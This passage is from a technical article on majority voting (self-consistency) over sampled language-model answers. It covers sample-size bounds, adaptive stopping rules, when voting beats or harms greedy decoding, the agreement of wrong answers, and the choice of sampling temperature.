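Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that, for the closest rival, this is the true exponential rate as n grows. They also give a normal approximation, which is usually closer to the real requirement. If three wrong answers share the remaining probability equally, the three methods give these numbers of samples for 95% confidence:

| Margin | Answer probabilities | Hoeffding | Sharper bound | Normal approximation |
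|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 52 | 31 | about 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.325, 0.225, 0.225, 0.225 | 819 | 445 | about 245 |

For up to about 50 samples, a program can also compute the exact probability that c fails to win by adding up the probabilities of every combination of vote counts in which that happens.

In the bike example, the answer 25 had a total probability of 0.507 and 40 had 0.399, a margin of 0.108. The vote needs about 210 samples by the normal approximation and about 700 by the Hoeffding bound. With the 40 samples that Wang and colleagues used, a vote on this invented distribution would return 40 instead of 25 nearly a quarter of the time.

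### Why voting levels off while pass@N keeps rising

Once the most probable answer wins the vote on nearly every question, more samples barely change the results. Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct, keeps rising. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct, and it approaches 1 for any p above 0. On problem 30, where GPT-OSS-20B was right in 14 of 85 samples, five samples include a correct one about 59% of the time and twenty do so about 97% of the time. The majority vote's chance of being right on this problem falls towards 0 as the number of samples grows.

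Achieving accuracy equal to pass@N requires a way to recognise a correct sample whenever there is one. Komiyama and colleagues compared a vote over five GPT-OSS-20B samples with a hypothetical selector that can always do this, so its accuracy is pass@5.

| Benchmark | One sample | Vote over five | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 88.1% | 91.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.3% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
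| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.7% | 70.1% | 86.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 93.9% | 95.3% | 95.6% |

On MATH500, the vote is already correct on nearly every question where at least one sample is correct. Part of the 16-point gap on GPQA-Diamond comes from lucky guesses, since the questions have four options and five random guesses include the right one 76% of the time. No selector could identify those lucky guesses without knowing the subject, so the gap overstates what a better selector could gain.

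The gains from extra votes shrink early. Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 to 17 votes raised accuracy by 0.19 to 0.56 points for four model configurations on SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. On 14 older sets of stored samples, the change ranged from a loss of 0.22 points to a gain of 3.33. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy leveled off early on grade-school problems but took more votes to level off on competition problems. They suggest that models spread their probability over more answers when a problem is hard.

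Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, describe drawing more parallel samples as one of three ways to use more computation, alongside longer reasoning and repeated revision. They report that each raises accuracy up to a limit. They tested the methods separately on only three International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with five trials each, so the results give little evidence of where the limit lies.

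### Stopping early with Best-of-∞

The formula for n depends on the margin, which nobody knows before sampling. A fixed n is also wasteful, because a few samples are enough when the model always gives the same answer. With an adaptive rule, we check the answers as they arrive and stop once the leading answer seems secure.

The algorithm of Komiyama and colleagues approximates the unlimited vote in this way. It has to allow for answers that haven't appeared yet, so it starts from a *Dirichlet process*, a prior over answer distributions that doesn't require a list of possible answers. A parameter α sets how much weight unseen answers get. After n samples the process gives a fresh answer a probability of α/(α + n), so with their choice of α = 0.3 that is 13% after two samples and 1.5% after twenty. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

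1. Draw a sample, extract its answer and update the counts.
2. Generate 1,000 possible answer distributions that fit the counts, with an extra slot of weight α for unseen answers.
3. Let P be the share of these distributions in which the current leader is the most probable answer. Compute the Bayes factor, s × P/(1 − P), where s is the number of different answers seen so far.
4. Stop if the Bayes factor has reached a threshold B, or if the number of samples has reached a maximum. Return the most frequent answer.

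The Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the leader is the most probable answer and that it isn't. P/(1 − P) gives the odds after seeing the data, and multiplying by s removes the odds the leader would have had beforehand if all the candidates had been equally likely.

For the five chains on the bike question, taken in order, the experiments' settings give roughly these values:

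| Samples so far | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 25 | 14 |
| 25, 25 | 37 |
| 25, 25, 40 | 4 |
| 25, 25, 40, 45 | 3 |
| 25, 25, 40, 45, 25 | 7 |

With B = 30, the algorithm stops after two samples and returns 25, but with B = 100 it is still sampling after five. If all the samples had agreed, the factor would have reached 89 after three and 204 after four, so four would have been enough for B = 100. The calculation is less reliable at high thresholds, because a factor of 300 with one answer seen means that only about 3 of the 1,000 generated distributions put an unseen answer first.

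Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and some of these models on GPQA-Diamond and MATH500. They generated at least 80 answers per problem with each model, mostly at temperature 0.6, and replayed the stopping rule on the stored answers with a maximum of 100 samples.

For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, an average of three adaptive samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten matched a fixed 100. The saving in tokens was smaller because the algorithm stops early on easy problems, whose answers are short, and uses most of its samples on hard ones, whose answers are long. The reported overall saving in computation was two to five times. Answers that the parser couldn't read were removed, which makes the weaker models look better.

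### Mixing models

The same algorithm can draw each sample from one of several models, chosen at random with fixed weights. With only one sample, mixing can't beat the best model, because the expected accuracy is a weighted average of the models' accuracies. With many samples, the majority vote converges to the most probable answer under the weighted average of the models' answer distributions. The correct answer can be the most probable on more problems under this average than under any single model, so mixing can help.

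For each problem, the weights under which the correct answer wins form a region bounded by flat faces. The best weights lie in as many of these regions as possible, and Komiyama and colleagues find them by solving a mixed-integer linear program. Their main example on AIME 2025 combines GPT-OSS-20B, which has a limit of 90.0%, with a model that has a limit of 73.0%, and reaches 93.3%.

The paper identifies the second model as Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 in its introduction but as Phi-4-reasoning in an appendix. The results table lists Phi-4-reasoning at 83.3%, and the counts for each problem support that model. Phi-4-reasoning's most frequent answer was right on problem 30, which GPT-OSS-20B got wrong, and a mixture of the two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 solves 28 of the 30 problems.

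The improvement from 90.0% to 93.3% is therefore one more problem solved. Choosing weights also requires problems with known answers. When Komiyama and colleagues fitted weights on AIME 2024 and applied them to AIME 2025, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 three-model combinations (64%) and did worse in the rest.

### Other stopping rules, and what they guarantee

Earlier adaptive rules were simpler. Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses only the top two answers and computes the probability that the leader is truly ahead. With no prior preference, that probability is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%, after three identical samples. Early-stopping self-consistency, from 2024, stops when a window of samples shows little disagreement. Komiyama and colleagues compared their rule with Adaptive-Consistency on three models and found it at least as good in every case and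 better in several.

None of these rules keeps the chance of stopping on the wrong leader below a chosen level. The proof in Best-of-∞ covers only the limit in which the threshold and the maximum number of samples both go to infinity. A guarantee is hard to get because the program checks the counts after every sample, and with enough checks a wrong leader will look convincing by chance.

The *martingale majority certificate* of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan solves this with a betting argument. Before each draw, the program records the current leader A and runner-up B, and picks a number θ between one half and 1. It keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplying it by 2θ if the new sample is A and by 2(1 − θ) if it is B. Any other answer leaves the total unchanged. If A is no more probable than B, the total can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/ε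 is then at most ε, however often the program checks. With θ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the total has to reach 10, which six A samples in a row would achieve.

A second total tests the leader in the same way against all the remaining answers combined. The program stops when both totals reach 1/ε. If it runs out of budget first, it has no certificate and could decline to answer.

The guarantee requires many samples. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, the certificate at ε = 0.1 used an average of 74.9 of a maximum 100 samples and kept the full vote's accuracy of 62.2%. Best-of-∞ matched a 100-sample vote on the same benchmark with about ten samples, but it used a much stronger model, whose answers agree more often. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of samples as 2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε), where p₁ and p₂ are the top two probabilities. For the bike question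 at ε = 0.1, this gives about 360 samples.

The second test is also stricter than it needs to be. On problem 13, GPT-OSS-20B's correct answer had about 20% of the samples, and every rival had less. The test would still almost never certify it, because the rivals combined have more of the samples than it does, even without the runner-up. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a lower limit on the leading answer's probability with an upper limit on the probability of any answer that hasn't appeared. At ε = 0.05, that upper limit is 24% after 20 samples and 6.6% after 100.

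In one simulation built to resemble a language model's spread of answers, CITE certified the right answer in 93% of runs within 512 samples. The martingale certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples. However, CITE requires the user to name the answer to test before sampling starts, for example by taking the winner of a small separate batch.

These rules treat each question separately. *PETS* (2026) instead divides a sampling budget among many questions, using a warm-up stage to decide which ones get more samples.

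The guarantees all concern the most probable answer, which may be wrong, and assume independent samples. Some systems save computation by generating the start of a chain once and branching every sample from it, so the samples are no longer independent. On the bike question, the shared opening would be "60 − 20" with probability 0.6. Every branch would then come from a distribution in which 40 has probability 0.665, and the vote would settle on 40 no matter how many branches the program drew.

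*Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) measures this loss with the correlation ρ between samples. When estimating an average, n correlated samples give the same precision as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With a shared opening, ρ for the answer 25 is 0.41, so even a million branches give the same precision as about 2.4 independent samples.

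The same formula applies to claims about a model as a whole, because samples from one question resemble each other more than samples from different questions. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured a ρ of 0.48 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems. A certificate run on one problem at a time classed the model's most likely answer as reliable on 24% of them, although that answer had less than half of the probability on average across the benchmark. The certificates were valid for those particular problems, but the paper shows that a fixed number of samples gives the most information about the model in general when each sample comes from a different problem.

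## When does voting beat greedy decoding, and when does it do worse?

A majority vote with enough samples returns the model's most probable answer. It therefore beats greedy decoding on questions where only that answer is right, and does worse where only the greedy answer is right. In the 2022 experiments, voting fixed far more errors than it introduced. Later studies found smaller gains, an occasional overall loss, and many individual questions on which voting lowers the chance of a correct answer.

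The measured gain from voting also depends on the baseline, which is the greedy answer in some studies and one random sample in others. In the bike example, greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer, 40, while a random sample is right about half the time. A vote that returns the correct answer, 25, gains 100 percentage points over greedy decoding but only 49 over a random sample.

The two baselines also differ on real benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested UL2-20B, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, on AQuA, a benchmark of multiple-choice algebra problems. Greedy decoding got 23.6% right, one sample at T = 0.5 got 19.7%, and a vote over five samples got 24.9%. Voting therefore gained 1.3 points over greedy decoding and 5.2 over a single sample.

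### The 2022 results

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on UL2-20B, two larger Google models (LaMDA-137B and PaLM-540B) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results of ten runs. Their baseline was greedy decoding with the same chain-of-thought prompt. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the vote did better with every model:

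| Model | Greedy | Vote over 40 | Gain in points | Net share of greedy errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 | 10% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 | 13% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 | 45% |

UL2-20B, the weakest model, gained least because it rarely solves these problems, so the correct answer is seldom its most common one. PaLM-540B's gain means that on at least 17.9% of the questions, its greedy answer was wrong but the most common answer among its samples was right.

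Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on 12 benchmarks of arithmetic, commonsense and symbol manipulation. Across the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, voting beat greedy decoding in 58 and tied it in two. Both ties came on a task that asks for the last letters of four words, where UL2-20B scored 0% and LaMDA-137B scored 8.2% with either method. Gains were also small where greedy decoding was already nearly perfect. On the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, voting raised PaLM-540B's score from 95.3% to 96.4%.

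Voting helped most when the prompt was poor. With only "Let's think step by step" and no worked examples, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2%. LaMDA-137B's greedy accuracy fell from 17.1% to 14.9% when the worked examples contained wrong numbers, but a vote over 40 samples still reached 23.4%. On some tasks, asking for reasoning made greedy answers worse. In e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-540B scored 85.8% without reasoning and 81.0% with it, while voting over the reasoned answers gave 88.4%.

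A possible objection is that 40 samples cost much more than one greedy run, so another way of spending the same computation might do as well. Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives. One was beam search with as many beams as the vote had samples, on UL2-20B:

| Method | AQuA, 1 path | AQuA, 5 | AQuA, 10 | MultiArith, 1 path | MultiArith, 5 | MultiArith, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best beam | 23.6% | 19.3% | 16.1% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 11.3% |
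| Vote over the beams | 23.6% | 19.8% | 21.2% | 10.7% | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| Vote over samples | 19.7% | 24.9% | 25.3% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

On AQuA, the best beam got worse as the number of beams grew, consistent with the earlier finding that more search doesn't reliably give better text. Voting over the beams recovered some of the loss but still scored lower than voting over samples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the most probable beams tend to be similar. The evidence from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, is much weaker, because beam search was slightly ahead at five paths and slightly behind at ten, and the sampling results varied by about a point between runs.

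The other alternative was to keep greedy decoding and change the prompt. With LaMDA-137B, voting over the greedy answers from 40 different orderings of the worked examples raised GSM8K accuracy only from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 samples from one prompt reached 27.7%. Voting over the greedy answers from three separately written sets of examples gave 18.6%, though with only three answers. Both 40-answer methods used the same aggregator, so the difference came from how they produced the answers. Because every run was still greedy, shuffling the examples may leave many of the model's less likely reasoning paths unexplored.

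Most of the gain arrived early. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, because accuracy usually levels off quickly after that.

### Questions that a vote breaks

Voting's accuracy gain over greedy decoding is the share of questions where only the vote is right (the help rate) minus the share where only the greedy answer is right (the harm rate). A gain of 1.5 points could come from 2% helped and 0.5% harmed, or from 12% helped and 10.5% harmed.

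Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, measured both rates for two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They ran each model at 16-bit precision and again with its weights compressed to 4 bits, as people do to fit models onto phones and laptops. On the first 200 problems of GSM8K and of MATH-500, they compared one greedy answer with a vote over five samples at T = 0.7.

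| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Vote over 5 | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
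| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Voting beat greedy decoding in seven of the eight cases and lost by 3 points in the other, the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500. That loss is weak evidence because it comes from one run, in which voting helped on 8 questions and harmed 14. If helping and harming were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time. The evidence that voting turns some correct greedy answers into wrong ones is stronger, because the harm rate was at least 3% in every case, including those where voting won.

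Across the four model versions, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes on 80–90% of the questions that voting harmed. On 42–67% of the harmed questions, the correct answer was among the five samples but lost. The 16-bit Qwen model gave 3.8 different answers on average in its five samples, and on 72% of all questions the winning answer had at most two votes. Compression made the answers vary even more.

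These figures don't show how much of the harm would remain with more samples. A vote can lose a correct greedy answer because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because five samples aren't enough to find the most probable answer. More samples fix only the second problem. When answers are this scattered, a five-sample vote will often miss the most probable one, so having too few samples probably causes a good part of the harm. Yang and colleagues expect the harm to shrink with more samples but didn't test this.

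### When the average rises and most questions get worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured harm differently, by comparing each question's chance of a correct answer from one random sample with its chance from a vote over 64 samples. The study drew 64 samples per question at T = 0.7 from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a four-option benchmark. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

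Voting can be more accurate on average than a single random sample even when it does worse on most questions, because its total gains can exceed its total losses. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions. On six of them, 20% of the model's samples are correct and a wrong answer is more common. On the other four, 45% are correct and the correct answer is the most common. One random sample is right on average (6 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.45) / 10 = 30% of the time. A vote with unlimited samples is always wrong on the six and always right on the four, so it averages 40%. Voting loses 20 percentage points on each of the six questions but gains 55 on each of the other four.

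Results were less consistent on the real questions, where the change per question ranged from a 47-point loss to a 66-point gain with Qwen, and from a 46-point loss to a 70-point gain with Llama.

Low accuracy almost automatically leads to a high rate of harm. When the correct answer isn't the most common one, a large vote reduces its chance of winning to nearly zero, which is a loss unless the chance was already zero. Qwen's vote was right on 36.9% of questions and wrong on about 63%. Some of those wrong questions had almost no correct samples to lose, which leaves a figure near the reported 56.6%. For a model whose vote is right on 90% of questions, voting could cause this harm on only about 10%. Llama is also a weak test case, since guessing would score 25%.

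Much of Qwen's average gain came from an easier part of the benchmark, the 47 questions Bahuguna used to form the hypotheses. Voting raised Qwen's accuracy on those questions from about 42% to 53%. On the other 151 questions, Qwen scored 31.8% both from one sample and from the full vote. Bahuguna fixed the predictions before testing them on those 151 questions, where the harm rates were 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

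When some questions are easy and others hard, average accuracy can also rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. This happens, for example, with two yes-or-no questions, one with 80% correct samples and the other with 45%.

| Samples | Vote right, 80% question | Vote right, 45% question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 94% | 41% | 67% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 31% | 65% |
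| 101 | nearly 100% | 16% | 58% |

Accuracy on the easy question makes most of its gain within a few samples, while accuracy on the hard one keeps falling slowly. Chen, Davis and colleagues described this pattern in 2024. Bahuguna looked for it on the 151 questions and didn't find it, even though the benchmark had the required mix of difficulties. Average accuracy there changed by only about half a point between 1 and 64 samples.

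### Attempts to choose when to vote

Someone who asks a question doesn't know whether voting will help on it, so the decision to vote should depend on its average effect. The harm to individual questions would matter more if a program could recognise them and use fewer samples there. Bahuguna estimated that a program that always chose the best number of samples from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 would reach 48.6% accuracy for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These estimates are too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score the result. Correcting for this leaves a gain of roughly 10 to 12 points over a single sample for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

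Bahuguna tested two *gates*, rules that use a few samples to determine whether to draw more. The agreement gate draws 8 samples and returns the most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise, it votes over 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about a tenth of a point below always voting over 64, but used an average of only 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried beat plain voting by a meaningful amount.

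The gate's design is part of the reason. When most of 8 samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, and when they don't, the gate runs the 64-sample vote anyway. It never returns a single random sample, which would preserve the 20% chance of a correct answer in the example above. Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

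The entropy gate uses token probabilities instead. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so it is low when one token is nearly certain. The gate draws four samples and returns their most common answer if the average entropy of their tokens is below a threshold. Otherwise it votes over 64 samples. On the 151 questions with stored probabilities, the gate matched plain voting to within about a tenth of a point for both models, but Bahuguna picked the threshold on the same questions.

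Average entropy over the whole chain reflected how predictable the prose was and had almost nothing to do with the answer. In a later set of Qwen samples, the chains averaged 602 tokens, of which one was the answer. Leaving out the answer token changed the average entropy only from 0.2232 to 0.2237.

Bahuguna then used 12,672 new samples from Qwen to compare the probability of the option letter the model wrote as its answer with that of the next most likely letter. When a sample disagreed with the most common answer to its question, the model was typically just as certain of its letter as in the other samples, and the median odds in favour of that letter were at least 780 million to one. The reasoning seems to have settled the answer by the time the model reaches the answer token, so the token's probability can't show which of several conflicting chains to trust.

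Across questions, this signal was somewhat informative, since odds above about 22,000 to one appeared in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But that difference arises because the model is more certain on some questions than on others. Between correct and incorrect samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to +2.1). Bahuguna didn't build a gate on this signal, and a rule that used only its extreme values might still work.

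Bahuguna also tried to estimate the best number of samples from a small first batch, using an idea from Chen and colleagues. An early version of the study reported that this beat a simpler rule with batches of 4 and 8. Bahuguna then repeated the calculation with 20 random seeds and withdrew both claims, because the advantage held for 14 seeds with batches of 8 and for only 8 seeds with batches of 4.

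The gate of Yang and colleagues runs greedy decoding first and then decides whether to vote at all. Their best version mostly used 12 measurements, including the model's average confidence on the greedy run, its token entropy, and counts of words and commas in the question. It skipped the vote on 45–99% of questions and kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting, while generating 36–79% fewer chains. The accuracy figure is uncertain, with intervals that reach down to 76–86%, and the researchers chose the threshold on the same questions they used to report results. The 99% figure comes from the 4-bit Qwen model, where voting added only half a point, so the gate in effect switched voting off.

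The gates in both studies therefore saved computation without improving accuracy. Bahuguna concludes that closing the gap to the ceiling probably requires a signal from outside the model's own samples, such as a trained verifier.

### Why wrong samples agree

Majority voting does worst when many samples give the same wrong answer. This could happen when each sample is drawn independently from fixed answer probabilities for the question, and the most likely answer is wrong. Or something could make the samples in a batch correlated, such as a prompt that pushes them all toward the same answer.

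*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the agreement the fixed probabilities explain. It uses runs of 32 or 50 samples, with several runs for most questions.

1. Take a run in which the vote was wrong, and record its agreement.
2. Estimate the model's answer probabilities for that question from its other runs only.
3. Simulate many new runs as independent draws from those probabilities, and keep the ones in which the vote is wrong.
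4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average in the real ones.

A ratio of 100% means that fixed probabilities are enough to explain the agreement. Step 2 needs to use other runs because probabilities estimated partly from the run being tested would fit it too well.

When GPT-4.1's vote was wrong on GPQA-Diamond, the winning answer had on average about 87% of the votes, compared with about 79% in the simulation. If the model had spread its wrong samples evenly over the three wrong options, the winner would have had less than 40%. So most of the agreement came from the model favouring a particular wrong option on each question.

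For GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, fixed probabilities explained 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, they explained practically all of it on both benchmarks, with ratios of 100–106%. Zhang and colleagues attributed the excess over 100% to noise in the estimated probabilities.

The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models may come entirely from how the data were collected. The GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people in a graduate course, each with their own prompt, and the temperatures weren't recorded. The open models all ran with one prompt at T = 0.7. If prompts shift a model's preferences, runs by different people will vary more than they would if the probabilities were fixed. Zhang and colleagues found that simulating preferences that vary from run to run more than accounts for the AIME gap, but their data can't separate the effect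 of the model from that of the prompts.

For the open models, the result supports the independence assumption behind the sample-size formulas. It also means that an 87% vote for a wrong option looks the same as an 87% vote for a right one, and further samples will confirm the wrong option. The five open models didn't all do badly with voting, though. The largest, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 22.2% of the AIME problems per sample and 26.6% by vote.

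### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Bahuguna's two models lack the long reasoning phase of most current models. An attempt to add reasoning models through a paid service failed because they cost too much. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, used all 4,096 tokens it was allowed without producing an answer.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested open-weight models. The central comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length or answer more directly depending on a switch in the prompt format. The weights stay the same, so differences in training can't explain the result. The study added four more models for comparison and drew eight samples per problem from each model and mode at T = 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. The baseline for accuracy was a single sample.

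Althoubi measured how alike the wrong answers are with a *collision index*, the chance that two different wrong samples, picked at random from one problem, give the same answer. If a problem has n wrong samples, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, suppose five wrong samples on the bike question give 40, 40, 40, 45 and 55. The index is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. It would be 1 if all five gave 40 and 0 if all five differed. The study averages the index over problems with at least two wrong samples.

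Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (school mathematics competition) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option knowledge questions) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

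If reasoning made no difference, the probability of a rise in all ten comparisons would be about 0.001. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they share models and problems, and the intervals for four of the ten differences include zero. The consistency across two models and five benchmarks is better evidence than any single row.

A reasoning model also makes errors on fewer problems, presumably harder ones, so the two averages cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the index rose in the other nine. The median rise was 0.124, close to the 0.133 in the full data.

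Wrong answers that agree are harder to outvote, but this matters only when half or fewer of the samples are correct. With five or more correct samples out of eight, the correct answer wins even if all the wrong samples agree.

Reasoning also makes such minority cases rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were correct on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME and from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA-Diamond. These shares include problems with no correct sample, which no vote can get right. With reasoning on, there are therefore fewer problems where the spread of wrong answers can decide the vote, but on those problems the wrong samples are more likely to give the same answer. The two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy.

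In the minority cases, there is suggestive evidence that concentration hurts. Counting only problems with at least one correct sample, Qwen3-8B's vote found the correct answer 6.7% of the time with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Across all eight models, the pattern held in 13 of 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, which Althoubi considers too weak to confirm the effect. Reasoning models have few problems of this kind, so there is little data to compare.

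Raw gains from voting are misleading because they depend on how much room a model has to improve. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added an average of 1.1 points for the four models with reasoning and 3.5 points for the four without. But the models with reasoning already scored 94.8–96.4% from a single sample, and both groups gained almost exactly a quarter of the points still available to them. On the harder AIME problems, voting added 9.2 points with reasoning and 4.7 without.

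Althoubi suggests that Bahuguna's agreement gate failed because errors were concentrated. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's models had no separate reasoning mode. The collision index was already about 0.6 on GPQA-Diamond with reasoning off, which suggests that a set of four plausible options causes much of the concentration by itself.

In the same data, one sample with reasoning scored higher on MATH-500 than a vote over eight direct answers, and it used fewer tokens. With Qwen3-8B, the reasoned sample scored 94.8% using about 5,300 tokens per problem, while the vote scored 89.4% using about 9,600. With Qwen3-32B, the reasoned sample scored 95.8% using about 4,400 tokens, while the vote scored 89.8% using about 7,000.

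### Voting with frontier models

Few studies have measured voting on the strongest closed models, and one of them is hard to trust. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 100 GSM8K problems, with one sample at T = 0.7 as the baseline. Voting over five samples raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 81% to 86%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 98% with one sample.

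The baselines are implausibly low, since a version of GPT-3 scored 78.0% on this benchmark by voting in 2022 and GPT-5.2 is a far stronger model. The set-up is the likely cause. Mehta limited each answer to 1,024 tokens and extracted it with a chain of patterns, one of which accepts any number after an equals sign at the end of a line and so can pick up an intermediate result. Some problems must also be missing from Claude's 74.3%, because a score on 100 problems would be a whole percentage. The drop may be due to truncated or misread answers as much as to voting.

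In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The test consists of multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning and reading. Ku compared a vote over five samples with the first of the five. On an official 77-question test that appeared after all the models' training data ended, voting improved accuracy by 0 to 2.6 percentage points, or at most two questions. On 1,037 questions from older tests, the gains stayed below 2 points.

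GPT-5 got 98.8% of the 1,037 questions right from one sample, leaving about 12 wrong, so even a perfect aggregator could add only 1.2 points. Voting couldn't have corrected most of the remaining errors, because the models usually gave the same wrong answer in all five samples.

Models can also repeat the same wrong answer when a question is reworded. Bahuguna describes a separate 2026 experiment, by a different Zhang et al., that gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several equivalent wordings. Both models were right about 90% of the time. Of their errors, 60% came on questions where at least 80% of the wordings gave consistent answers, and in 77.7% of those cases the wrong answer was identical in every wording. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent, so adding votes from the other model would correct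 fewer of them than you would expect from its accuracy.

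## At what temperature should the samples be drawn?

The voting experiments described so far mostly used temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7. Voting needs some randomness because at very low temperatures nearly every sample repeats the greedy answer, so a wrong greedy answer makes the vote wrong too. At high temperatures the samples vary more, but more of them contain mistakes, and the votes spread over so many answers that a vote over few samples may not pick the most probable one.

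Temperature also changes which answer is most probable. In the X, Y, Z example, X leads Z by 0.44 to 0.35 at T = 0.25, and drawing more samples at that temperature can't change this. If Z is correct, one sample is right 35% of the time, a vote over 101 samples about 15% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 almost never, so only a higher temperature helps. If X is correct, the low temperature is better.

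The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. Suppose that at T = 0.5 a model gives the right answer with probability 0.35, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and otherwise an answer that never comes up twice. At T = 1 the right answer falls to 0.30, but the wrong one falls further, to 0.22. With ties broken at random, a vote is right this often:

| Samples | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
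|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% |
| 5 | 39% | 48% |
| 100 | about 13% | about 87% |

Someone who can afford one sample should use the lower temperature here, and someone who can afford five should use the higher one.

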